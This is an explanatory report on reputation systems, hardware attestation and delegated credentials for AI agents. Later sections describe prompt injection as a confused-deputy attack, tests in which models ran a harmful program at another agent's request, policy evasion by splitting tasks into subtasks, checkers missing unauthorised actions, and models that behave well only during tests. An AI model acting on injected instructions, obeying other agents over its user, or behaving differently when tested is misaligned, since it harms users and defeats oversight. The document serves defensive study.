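Each peer's scaled ratings add up to one, so no peer gains influence by handing out enormous ratings. The matrix C contains these numbers. A peer that has given no positive ratings trusts the pre-trusted peers, a few peers the designers consider reliable from the start, such as the network's first members. The vector p divides one unit of trust among them.

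The program starts with the scores t = p and repeats one step until the scores stop changing:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a p

Here Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so each peer collects the opinions that others hold of it, weighted by those peers' scores. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that returns to the pre-trusted peers at every step. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten steps.

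Suppose Petra is the only pre-trusted peer. She gives 0.9 of her trust to Quinn and 0.1 to Mallory, who once sent her a good file. Quinn gives all his trust to Petra. Mallory creates a fake peer, and the two give all their trust to each other. If a were 0, trust would flow from Petra to this pair and never return, so the pair would end up with all of it. If a is 0.2, the final scores are 0.47 for Petra, 0.34 for Quinn, 0.10 for Mallory and 0.08 for the fake.

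The pre-trusted peer therefore prevents a takeover, but a fake can still raise an attacker's score. Mallory would score 0.04 with no fake and without rating anyone, and the fake more than doubles that score.

### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks of about 100 peers. When 40 per cent of the peers were malicious and rated only one another highly, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. Much of that 10 per cent came from honest peers, which the simulation had send a fake file by mistake 5 per cent of the time.

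Attackers who also sent good files did better. When 20 of a network's 73 peers were malicious and sent good files half the time, 28 per cent of downloads were fake. In another attack, some malicious peers sent only good files, earned high scores and passed that trust to partners who sent only fakes. The attackers needed about 400 good uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads this way, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer mixed good files with bad.

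These spies exploited the assumption behind EigenTrust that peers who are honest about files are probably honest in rating others. In Jøsang's terms, EigenTrust automatically turns functional trust into referral trust. It doesn't separately measure how well a peer judges others, so a spy that provides only good files has as much influence as a peer that rates others perfectly.

The simulated network also sent 10 per cent of downloads to peers with no reputation, to give newcomers a chance to build one. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with thousands of new identities could dominate this group, discard each identity after one fake file and crowd out honest newcomers. They suggested making every new user solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that was hard for computers at the time.

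In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) disputed the claim that EigenTrust withstands collusion. In a simulated market, an attacker who exchanged links with 50 fake identities more than doubled their own score, and a group of real users who all praised one another also gained. Pre-trusted members posed a further risk, because fakes they created had scores nine times higher, on average, than other people's fakes. EigenTrust also ignores negative totals, so a peer assigns zero both to a peer that cheated it and to one it has never met.

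### Why no score can suit everyone

EigenTrust aims to give each peer one score for everybody to use. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score of this kind can resist Sybil attacks if it is symmetric. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the accounts doesn't change it. Giving every peer the same score would resist Sybil attacks, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which peers to trust.

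The reason is that an attacker can copy the whole network by creating a fake account for every real one and having the fakes rate one another exactly as the real accounts do. Because the copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, the fake version of the most respected member must get the same score as the real one. The attacker then controls an account with the best reputation in the network, without having deceived any honest person.

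Choosing a starting point breaks this symmetry. If Alice measures trust along chains that start from her own account, accounts in the copied network get no trust unless somebody she can reach has certified one of them. Cheng and Friedman found conditions under which such measures resist Sybil attacks. One measure that meets them is the maximum flow from Alice to each account. Fakes cannot increase the flow into Mallory's group, because all of it must pass through the honest people who certified Mallory.

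If Alice calculated the flow to each fake account separately, each one could still score as high as Mallory, because every calculation could reuse the same supply of trust. Levien's objection to judging keys one by one applies here too. Advogato avoids the problem by making all accounts share one supply.

A trust algorithm needs a starting point, but that alone does not stop people from benefiting from fake accounts. Traupman classes EigenTrust as symmetric because everyone uses the same pre-trusted peers. Strictly, those peers break the symmetry, since a copied network would not contain them. But the example with Petra shows that a fake can raise its creator's score, because trust that circulates between the two counts again each time it returns. Traupman proposed an alternative that calculates a separate score for each person asking. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*,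 accept that fakes will bring some benefit and limit it by making trust decay as accounts pass it on.

The result means that an account's trustworthiness can't be safely judged until someone specifies who is asking or where the calculation starts. A browser starts from the roots its maker chose, a PGP user from their own key, and Advogato from the seed accounts its operators chose. A bad starting point is a common-cause failure, because everyone who uses it inherits the same mistakes.

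### Friendship as a defence

Starting with SybilGuard in 2006, researchers proposed using social networks to detect fake accounts. They assumed that an attacker can create accounts freely but finds it hard to befriend real people. Few links would then connect the fakes to everyone else, so a random walk along friendships that started from an honest user would rarely reach a fake. In a network of a million people, SybilLimit, a later scheme, let in roughly 10 to 30 fakes for each link between an attacker and an honest user.

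In 2010, Bimal Viswanath and colleagues found that several of these schemes worked in much the same way, ranking accounts by how closely they were connected to the trusted starting account. This worked when the honest users formed one well-connected group. But real networks contain many tight communities, such as schools or professions, with few links between them. Honest users in a distant community looked much like fakes, and an attacker who befriended people near the starting account could rank above these honest users.

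In 2013 Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They recommended giving each user a list of probably honest accounts from the community around that user, instead of trying to sort a whole network into real and fake accounts. This fits Cheng and Friedman's theorem, because the list depends on who asks.

Friendships also proved easier to fake than expected. In 2011 researchers at the University of British Columbia ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. People who already shared many friends with an account accepted its friend request up to 80 per cent of the time. Another study that year, of the Chinese network Renren, found that most fake accounts had no links to other fakes, so there was no separate cluster to detect.

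### Identities that AI can run

AI has made convincing fake identities cheaper to create and maintain. CAPTCHAs no longer require the human effort that EigenTrust's designers had in mind. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported a program that solved every image puzzle it was given in Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v2. Phone checks are also cheap to pass. A University of Cambridge price index published in December 2025 put the average price of verifying a fake account by text message at about 26 US cents with an American number and 10 cents with a British one.

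A fake also has to hold a conversation before people will vouch for it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and an AI, then choose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, people chose it 73 per cent of the time.

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI-run accounts could earn a reputation in a real community. They secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some comments claimed to come from a trauma counsellor or a victim of rape. Many members were outraged when the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. By then the accounts had collected more than 100 deltas. Members award a delta for a single argument,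 so the experiment does not show how often they would have vouched for these accounts as people.

Advogato's limit would still hold against such accounts, because it doesn't depend on fakes being hard to create. But the limit rises with each honest person an attacker fools. If Mallory used an AI to win certificates from Ben as well as Clara, the limit in Alice's network would double from three bad accounts to six.

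## Measured boot and remote attestation: chains that start in hardware

A certificate can show which key belongs to a bank, and a trust metric can determine which accounts to accept, but neither shows what software the computer at the other end is running. An intruder who has replaced the software on the bank's server can still use the bank's key. Software on the server cannot reliably check itself. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can disable that program. Engineers therefore start the chain in hardware, which is much harder for an intruder to change.

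### Checking the next stage or recording it

A computer starts in stages. The firmware, software built into the machine, runs first and starts the bootloader. The bootloader starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts the applications. Each stage controls what runs next, so a compromised bootloader can load a compromised kernel.

In secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. As Microsoft describes it, the firmware holds a list of accepted signers and programs, and a list of revoked ones that takes precedence. Another set of keys can authorise changes to these lists. A single platform key can authorise changes to that set of keys or turn secure boot off, so it is the trust anchor.

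Measured boot does not block anything. Each stage calculates a hash of the next and records it in a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), before handing over control. The chip's designers aimed to add no more than a dollar to the price of a computer. It keeps the hashes in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only ask the chip to extend a register, which means calculating

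new value = H(old value ‖ hash of component)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end.

coreboot's *Measured Boot*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project, calls this process of measuring the next stage and then passing control "transitive trust". The term is narrower here than elsewhere. The firmware's maker needs no opinion of the kernel, because each stage only has to record the next one accurately. Somebody outside the machine then decides whether the recorded software deserves confidence.

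### Why a later stage cannot erase the record

Suppose the firmware, bootloader and kernel each measure what they start. The register resets to a fixed value, written here as 0, whenever the computer restarts.

| Stage that measures | Component it measures | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | bootloader, with hash b | R1 = H(0 ‖ b) |
| Bootloader | kernel, with hash k | R2 = H(R1 ‖ k) |
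| Kernel | application, with hash a | R3 = H(R2 ‖ a) |

If an attacker replaces the bootloader with a false one whose hash is b′, the firmware records b′ before the false bootloader runs, so the register holds H(0 ‖ b′). To hide, the false bootloader would have to bring the register back to R1. The chip lets it change the register only by extending it, so it would need a value x for which H(H(0 ‖ b′) ‖ x) equals R1, and nobody can feasibly find one.

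The false bootloader can still misreport the next stage by recording k and loading a different kernel. The register then holds H(H(0 ‖ b′) ‖ k), which differs from R2, and every later value will also differ from the expected one. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the firmware then measures the false bootloader again. In general, the last genuine stage records the first false one before giving it control.

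This argument fails if the firmware is compromised, because it can record b whatever it loads. Osborn and Challener therefore say that the first code to run should be completely write-protected. In coreboot, the first block of code measures itself, so the chain rests on software. Processor makers have responded with features such as Intel's Boot Guard, in which the processor validates code that then checks that first block.

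### Asking a distant machine what it loaded

Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere read the record. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standards body's description of the process, published as RFC 9334, define its roles. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a rented server:

- The attester is the server, which produces evidence about itself.
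- The verifier checks that evidence.
- The relying party is the hospital, which acts on the verifier's result.
- The endorser, usually the hardware's manufacturer, vouches that the chip is genuine and protects its signing key.
- The reference-value provider, usually a software maker, supplies the hashes to expect.

The exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
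2. The server's chip signs the nonce together with the register values. The result is called a quote.
3. The server sends the quote, a log of the individual measurements, and a certificate for the chip's key.
4. The verifier follows the certificate to the manufacturer's root, then checks the signature and the nonce. It recalculates the register from the log and compares each hash with the reference values.
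5. The verifier signs its result, and the hospital decides whether to send the records.

Without the nonce, a compromised server could resend a quote from before the intrusion. But the nonce shows only that the chip signed recently, so the measurements may still date from a restart months earlier.

Microsoft uses this process in its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, a host machine must pass attestation before it can handle customers' data. If it fails, Azure blocks all communication with it until staff have investigated.

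### Counting the parties

Birkholz and colleagues point out that the relying party needs a trust relationship with only one entity, the verifier, because the verifier signs the results. That describes whose word the hospital accepts. The number of parties whose failure could harm it is larger. If a different organisation fills each position, the hospital depends on eight:

- the verifier's operator, and whoever writes the verifier's rules
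- whoever writes the hospital's own rules for acting on results
- the security chip's manufacturer
- the computer's manufacturer, which supplies the firmware and connects the chip to it
- the makers of the bootloader, the kernel and the application, who supply both the software and its expected hashes

A hospital that runs its own verifier and writes its own rules still depends on five. It could also ask an outside verifier to attest to the verifier's own software first, but somebody has to check that evidence too.

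### Test keys in finished products

The firmware-security company Binarly (2024) found platform keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST" on computers that people had bought. It reported that American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware for many computer makers, had generated the keys, probably as examples for its customers to replace. Hundreds of device models still used them as the trust anchor of secure boot. Binarly (2025) adds that the private half of one such key had leaked in 2023, and anyone who had it could defeat secure boot on the affected machines.

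Binarly named the problem PKfail and looked for it in tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. According to Candid.Technology, more than 10 per cent contained an untrusted platform key. The company found 22 such keys on almost 900 device models, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. According to the abstract of a talk in SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay*, the industry had known about the practice of shipping test keys since 2016.

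As with eMudhra's guessable keys, a simple check would have caught the fault, since the key's label included the warning. Measured boot can help because the chip can also record which keys the firmware accepts. Azure checks the platform key this way, but a home computer that never attests to anyone doesn't get this protection.

The repair relies on the owner to act. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, told users to install new firmware and pointed them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the test keys. A fault deeper in the chain can be harder to repair. Binarly notes that Boot Guard relies on a hash that the manufacturer fuses into the hardware and cannot easily change.

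### Stolen attestation keys

PKfail undermined a machine's check of its own software. A thief with an attestation key can deceive a remote verifier by signing a false report about any software.

Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, lets a program run in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields even from the operating system. The processor hashes the code it loads into the enclave, and a signed report carries that hash to a remote verifier. In August 2018 researchers from KU Leuven, the Technion and other universities disclosed Foreshadow, a processor flaw that let them read enclaves' secrets, including a machine's attestation key. SGX reports hid which machine had signed them, so one stolen key cast doubt on many honest machines. Intel issued processor updates and new attestation keys, and verifiers could then reject machines that lacked the updates.

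Newer chips can encrypt the memory of whole virtual machines, a technique called confidential computing, mainly so that customers can use a cloud company's computers without trusting its staff. In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on this technique. Battering RAM and WireTap affected servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix, affected servers with the current type.

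The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a machine, so that the attacker can place a device between the processor and the memory (SecurityWeek). The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's systems, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still accepted. With those keys, they could also run AI workloads on Nvidia's chips without any protection while still passing attestation.

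SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Both companies regard physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their products' protection. The position is consistent, but it matters to anyone relying on a report from a distant machine, because the attacker does not need to reach the hospital's server. The attacker can use a key from a machine they bought to sign a report that appears to come from a protected server, and that key also chains to the manufacturer's root. A verifier that accepts every chip from a manufacturer is exposed to everyone who owns one, much as a browser is exposed to every CA in its root store.

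Birkholz and colleagues had already described a remedy similar to pinning. The verifier can store the keys of particular machines, or an organisation can endorse only the machines it owns and keeps in a secure building. But if the building belongs to the cloud company, the hospital depends on that company's staff again.

Proposals published in 2026 still start from the same manufacturers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), for example, describes reports that show which safety program an AI agent ran. The signatures on these reports lead back to a root such as Amazon's or Intel's.

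### Below the lowest layer

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that the problem extends to the compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. He described a compiler altered to recognise two programs. When it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to the new version. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and the next compiler would still contain them. Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong.

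Thompson noted that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, and even in the processor's built-in instructions, where it would be harder to detect. Measured boot does not detect it either, because a reference value is the hash of a compiled program. If a software maker's compiler is altered, the maker publishes the hash of the altered program and the server passes the check.

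The same regress affects the chip's keys. A factory that installs attestation keys must protect them with other keys, and someone must have installed those securely too. Birkholz and colleagues call this recursive and say manufacturers commonly combine cryptography with physical security, which can be as simple as locked doors. Designers call the component at the bottom a root of trust, because nothing in the machine could detect its misbehaviour.

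David A. Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and always produces the same output from the same input, the final program should be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit. An attacker could still defeat the test by altering both compilers in the same way. The test therefore replaces confidence in one compiler with the weaker assumption that two compilers do not share a fault.

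### What a passed check proves

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a passed attestation as evidence that a machine started with the approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, the manufacturer's attestation system, and whether the list of approved hashes is up to date.

Attestation identifies the software a machine loaded but doesn't show whether that software behaves well. The malicious version of XZ Utils was an official release, so its hash would have matched the publisher's. Approved software can also contain an ordinary bug that an intruder can exploit after startup without changing any measurement register.

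### A hash of an AI model's weights

Several researchers want to use attestation to show which AI model is answering. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes that a protected environment hash the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) once, at startup, and sign the hash together with the verifier's nonce. For each answer, the environment would also sign a statement that ties this hash to the input, the model's standing instructions and the output.

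If the signed hash matches the expected one, the weights that the environment hashed at startup were identical to the ones used to calculate the expected hash. The environment does not hash the weights again for each answer, so the link between a particular answer and them depends on the hardware protecting the weights in memory and on the program actually using them.

The hash does not show who trained the model or on what data. It also does not measure how similar two models are, because a slight change to one weight produces a completely different hash, whether the change was harmless rounding or sabotage. The verifier also has to get the expected hash from somebody, most likely the company that made the model.

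*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) connects such a hash to a safety test. The model's owner and an auditor load the weights, the test program and the test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement of the score and the hashes to a public log. When a user later consults the model, an enclave hashes the weights again and stops if the result differs from the hash in the log. A company therefore cannot submit one model to the auditor and serve another unless somebody has broken the hardware's protection.

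They tried this on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 because the enclave had too little memory for the full model. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the full model 58.9 per cent. Producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. They expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

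Their prototype relies on Amazon's hardware. They suggest repeating each step on several manufacturers' systems so that users can choose which result to accept, though a break in any one system could then leak the weights. These systems may also fail together. TEE.fail exploited a weakness shared by Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext.

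The enclave version gave toxic responses in 2.4 per cent of one benchmark's test cases. A valid attestation of that figure would show that these weights produced that score on that data with that test program. It would not show how the model responds to other requests. Nor would it reveal a model that behaves well only during tests, since the model's hash is the same in use.

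## Delegated credentials: passing limited authority between programs and AI agents

Delegation passes on permission by letting someone who has permission to use a resource allow another party to use it on their behalf. Certificates and attestations do not give anyone permission to do anything.

Delegating and vouching fail in different ways. When a CA certifies a key as the bank's, its statement can be false, as DigiNotar's rogue certificates were. When Alice signs a statement that lets a program read her files, the signature itself creates the permission, much as a handoff creates a new "speaks for" link, so the statement can't be false, though signing it may be unwise. The file server only has to check that Alice had the permission to give and that each request stays within what she granted.

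### Lending a website's name for a week

Many websites hire a content delivery network, a company whose servers around the world respond to nearby visitors. To complete a secure connection, a server needs a private key that browsers accept for the site. If the website copies its main key to hundreds of locations, a thief could steal it from any of them and use it until the certificate expires or someone revokes it.

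Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues, in *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS*, describe an alternative for TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. It works like this:

1. The site keeps its main key on a protected server and uses it to sign a short statement. The statement contains a fresh public key, the signature method that goes with it, and an expiry time.
2. The delivery network's servers get this statement, which is the delegated credential, and the fresh private key.
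3. When Alice's browser connects, the nearby server sends the site's certificate chain and the credential, then proves that it has the fresh private key.
4. The browser checks the chain as usual. It then checks the signature on the credential, and that the site's certificate carries a mark permitting delegation.

The browser also rejects any credential with more than seven days left, even if a careless site issues one. The signature covers the site's whole certificate, so no one can attach the credential to a different certificate. Someone who steals the credential's private key can impersonate the site until the credential expires but cannot create another credential.

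The only way to revoke a delegated credential early is to revoke the site's certificate. Barnes and colleagues therefore reserve these credentials for parties that already have some trust relationship. The credential limits how long a content delivery network can act for the site, but little else. For up to a week, the network can read passwords and alter pages, as it could with the main key. Certificate Transparency logs do not record these credentials, so outsiders cannot use the logs to see who is acting for a site.

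Cloudflare, Facebook and Mozilla announced a trial of delegated credentials in 2019. A server may send a delegated credential only to a browser that has indicated support for it, so the site needs another way to authenticate itself to other visitors.

### Reducing a chain to what its links share

Other systems limit what the delegate may do. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) explains one such design, which came out of an IETF working group and drew on SDSI, a related naming scheme. SPKI certificates attach permissions directly to keys. If one authority instead tied a permission to a name and another tied the name to a key, an attacker could gain access by subverting either authority. With a direct link, the name matters only to people investigating a misdeed afterwards.

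An SPKI certificate has five parts: an issuer I, a subject S who receives the permission, a yes/no flag D for whether the subject may pass it on, the permission A, and the validity dates V. The relying party combines two certificates by the rule

⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ = ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩

provided that S₁ and I₂ are the same key, D₁ is "yes", and neither intersection is empty.

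Suppose a file server's own list gives Alice a permission, and Alice signs a certificate for Ben.

| | May pass it on? | Permission | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server to Alice | yes | read and write in /projects | 31 December |
| Alice to Ben | no | read and delete in /projects/report | 10 December |
| Result: server to Ben | no | read in /projects/report | 10 December |

Ben cannot delete, because Alice had no such permission to give, and he cannot write, because she did not pass that on. If he signs a certificate for Clara, the rule does not apply, because his flag is "no". In a chain of any length, the final permission is A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, which contains only what every part contains. This proves attenuation. Browsers do the same calculation for the permitted names in web certificates, but SPKI applies it to any kind of permission.

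SPKI's designers first planned to use a number that capped the depth of delegation, like the path length limit in web certificates. They dropped it because nobody could predict the right number. Even one person may need an extra delegation step, for instance to give a laptop a temporary key. A cap on depth also doesn't limit how many people one person can delegate to directly, which could still be a thousand.

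Some members wanted no control over delegation. They argued that a person who may not delegate can simply lend out the private key, or run a service that signs whatever a friend asks for. The group kept the yes/no flag, reasoning that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. The objection still holds for any credential, because a chain of signatures limits which requests the server accepts but cannot show who decided to make them.

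### Why nobody can remove a restriction from a macaroon

Certificate systems of this kind saw little use in cloud computing. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) suggests cost and complexity as possible reasons. Most cloud services rely instead on bearer tokens, secret strings that give access to anyone who presents them. Macaroons are bearer tokens that any holder can restrict further before passing them on.

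They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly calculate the tag for a new message, and nobody can work back from a tag to the key. A storage service with a secret key K creates a macaroon by choosing a random number N and calculating the first tag. Each added restriction uses the previous tag as its key:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, N)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "files 100 to 500 only")
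- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

Besides N and the list of restrictions, the macaroon contains only the latest tag. Suppose Alice holds the version ending in s₁, adds "read only", and gives Ben the version ending in s₂.

- Ben can add "until Friday" by calculating HMAC(s₂, "until Friday"). He does not need to contact Alice or the service.
- To drop "read only", he would have to present s₁, and he cannot work back to it from s₂.
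- To drop the file range and keep "read only", he would need HMAC(s₀, "read only"), and he does not have s₀.
- Adding "files 1 to 1,000" gains him nothing, because the service requires every restriction to hold.

The service starts from K, recalculates the tags and compares the last one with Ben's tag. The security chip in measured boot protects its record with a similar chain, though without a secret key.

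The protection works only against people who have never had an earlier tag. Alice still has s₁ and could give it to Ben later. A thief who copies Ben's macaroon can also use it, unless a restriction ties it to something the thief lacks, such as a particular network address.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, Alice could require a fresh proof from a login service that the user is Ben. The storage service does not need to know the login service or learn Ben's name. If the proof lasts only a few minutes, the login service can refuse to renew it, which works much like revocation.

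Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K and anyone with K could rewrite the restrictions. Biscuits, a later type of token, avoid this by using public-key signatures. According to Storj's *Secure access control in the decentralized cloud*, macaroons are built into that company's storage network, and PyPI, the main public library of Python software, uses them for its upload tokens. Slides from a talk by Madden (2024) list the lack of a standard as a reason not to adopt macaroons.

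### The confused deputy

Attenuation prevents a delegate from gaining authority, but it does not ensure that the delegate uses its authority for the right person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but the company's billing records were there too. A customer named the billing file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

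The system allowed this because the compiler did have permission to write there. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with good reason to write there. Staff added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

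Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the notes. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability to hand over for that file. Narrowing the compiler's permission to the statistics file would not have been enough, since a customer could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics.

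*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a version of the same problem. An AI follows instructions in text it reads, such as an email, which lets the email's sender use the authority of the AI's user. Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare. The compiler's code would have used the customer's capability for the notes every time, whereas a language model chooses which permission to use after reading all its input, including the attacker's text.

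### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, to reach a goal. Most agents get their permissions through OAuth, the standard that lets one app use a person's account at another service. The user approves a list of permissions, known as scopes, and the service gives the app a token that grants them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools, uses a version of OAuth. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, finds that this approach works well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation.

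*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures in which 21.9 per cent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared access keys. When an agent uses its user's credentials, the service's logs do not show whether the agent or the user acted.

The alternative is a token that names both the user and the party acting on the user's behalf. Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, defines a field called "act" for the acting party. The field can also list earlier parties in the chain, which is useful to auditors, but under the standard, services must ignore those earlier parties when deciding whether to allow a request.

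Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that a request for access identify the particular agent, so that Alice knows which one she is approving. After she approves, the agent would have to prove its own identity before it could collect the token. The draft expired in February 2026 without becoming a standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, also an individual's draft, tried to settle how different kinds of tokens should represent the acting party, because existing standards do it inconsistently.

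### Narrowing, capping and revoking along a chain of agents

Agents increasingly split a task and hand the parts to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handled one such handoff well, but that no deployed standard let a service verify a chain of them. Zhou and Zhang note in their 2026 survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise only coarse scopes.

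South describes two ways to narrow permissions at each step. An agent can ask a central server for a weaker token to give to its helper, which makes revocation simpler but adds a delay. If the token is a macaroon or biscuit, the agent can weaken it without the server, but the copies are then hard to revoke. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) summarises a prototype by Prakash that uses biscuits for longer chains. Checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the prototype rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

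A signed chain could also cap the number of further agents, but SPKI's designers had already identified a way around such a cap. An agent at the limit can still take requests from another agent and carry them out with its own token, so the chain gets longer but the service receives no additional signature.

Narrowing each token does not limit their combined authority. Suppose Alice's agent may spend $500 and gives each of five helpers a token for up to $500. Every token satisfies attenuation, yet together the helpers can spend $2,500 unless some system keeps a single running total. Zhou and Zhang's proposed system, Bounded Agents, tracks budgets and past actions for this reason. Its guarantee assumes the system approves actions one at a time.

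Revocation is the least settled part. Ellison suggested choosing a credential's lifetime by asking how long its issuer would let people act on a statement the issuer knew to be false. Even a short lifetime can let an agent do a great deal of damage. An agent that makes ten requests a second could make 3,000 more after losing its user's approval if its token lasted another five minutes. If it had to renew the token after every 20 requests, it could make at most 20 more, whatever its speed. Tallam reports that Parakhin, who proposed limiting tokens by count, found a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations. The drawback is more frequent contact with whoever renews the tokens.

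When one link in a chain is withdrawn, the system must determine what happens to the agents further down. VERA, another proposal that Zhou and Zhang describe, lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path of permission remains valid. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) consider an attacker who takes over an agent near the top of a chain after it has delegated work, when the agents below still have valid credentials. In their model, the original grant sets the most that agents may do, and warnings about any relevant agent in the chain can reduce what the others may currently do, while other branches of the work continue. They work through examples on paper, and their model depends on something else to detect and report the takeover.

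| Mechanism | Status in the 2026 sources |
|---|---|
| OAuth token for one agent acting for one user | in use |
| OAuth for connecting agents to tools under MCP | in use, with coarse scopes |
| "act" field naming the acting party | published standard, inconsistent in practice |
| Macaroons | in use at some services, no common standard |
| Consent procedure that names the agent | draft, expired February 2026 |
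| Tokens that agents narrow for one another | prototypes |
| Revocation along a chain of agents | proposals |

### How readily agents accept requests from other agents

These schemes limit what an agent can do with a request, but whether it accepts the request depends on the model. Matteo Lupinacci of the University of Calabria and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking language models that controlled a computer to run a harmful program on it. In the first version of the study, 7 of 17 models complied when a user made the request directly, and 14 complied when another agent made it, including some that had refused the user.

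In a revised version that tested 18 models, 17 complied when asked directly and all 18 complied when another agent asked. In both versions, most models accepted the other agent's request, but the versions differ greatly on how much the source of the request mattered. Both counted models that could be led to comply, so neither measures how often an agent would accept such requests in ordinary work. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

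Software that checks an agent's actions can also miss unauthorised ones. In a 2026 test cited by Tallam, the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed to flag 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. The test used deliberately ambiguous cases, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. Moving the decision out of the model can help. Tallam also summarises work by Palumbo and colleagues in which agents complied with policy 48 per cent of the time on their own and 93 per cent when a separate program enforced fixed rules.

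### Inside the permitted scope

The formal guarantee covers every request that reaches the service. If the service checks the macaroon correctly and K stays secret, no agent in the chain can use a read-only macaroon to write, even if another agent persuades it to try or every agent is malicious.

The guarantee doesn't cover how well the agent acts within those limits. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*", partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. In Jøsang's terms, a delegation carries neither functional nor referral trust. The signature is the same whether Alice granted the delegation after careful testing or by clicking "approve" on the hundredth request of the day.

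Permitted actions can also add up to something forbidden. Tallam cites a study in which attackers split a request into subtasks that each looked harmless but together broke an organisation's security policy. The attacks succeeded in 71 per cent of 14 business scenarios. Checking each token separately would not catch this, because each step was permitted.

More precise permissions leave less room for error. Sharma and colleagues proposed PAuth, which uses a task's description to work out which calls to expect to each service, and ties the values in those calls to their sources. Tallam reports that in the team's tests, every legitimate task succeeded and every injected attack triggered a warning. But a program still has to turn the description into permissions, and like an agent, it can misread the description.

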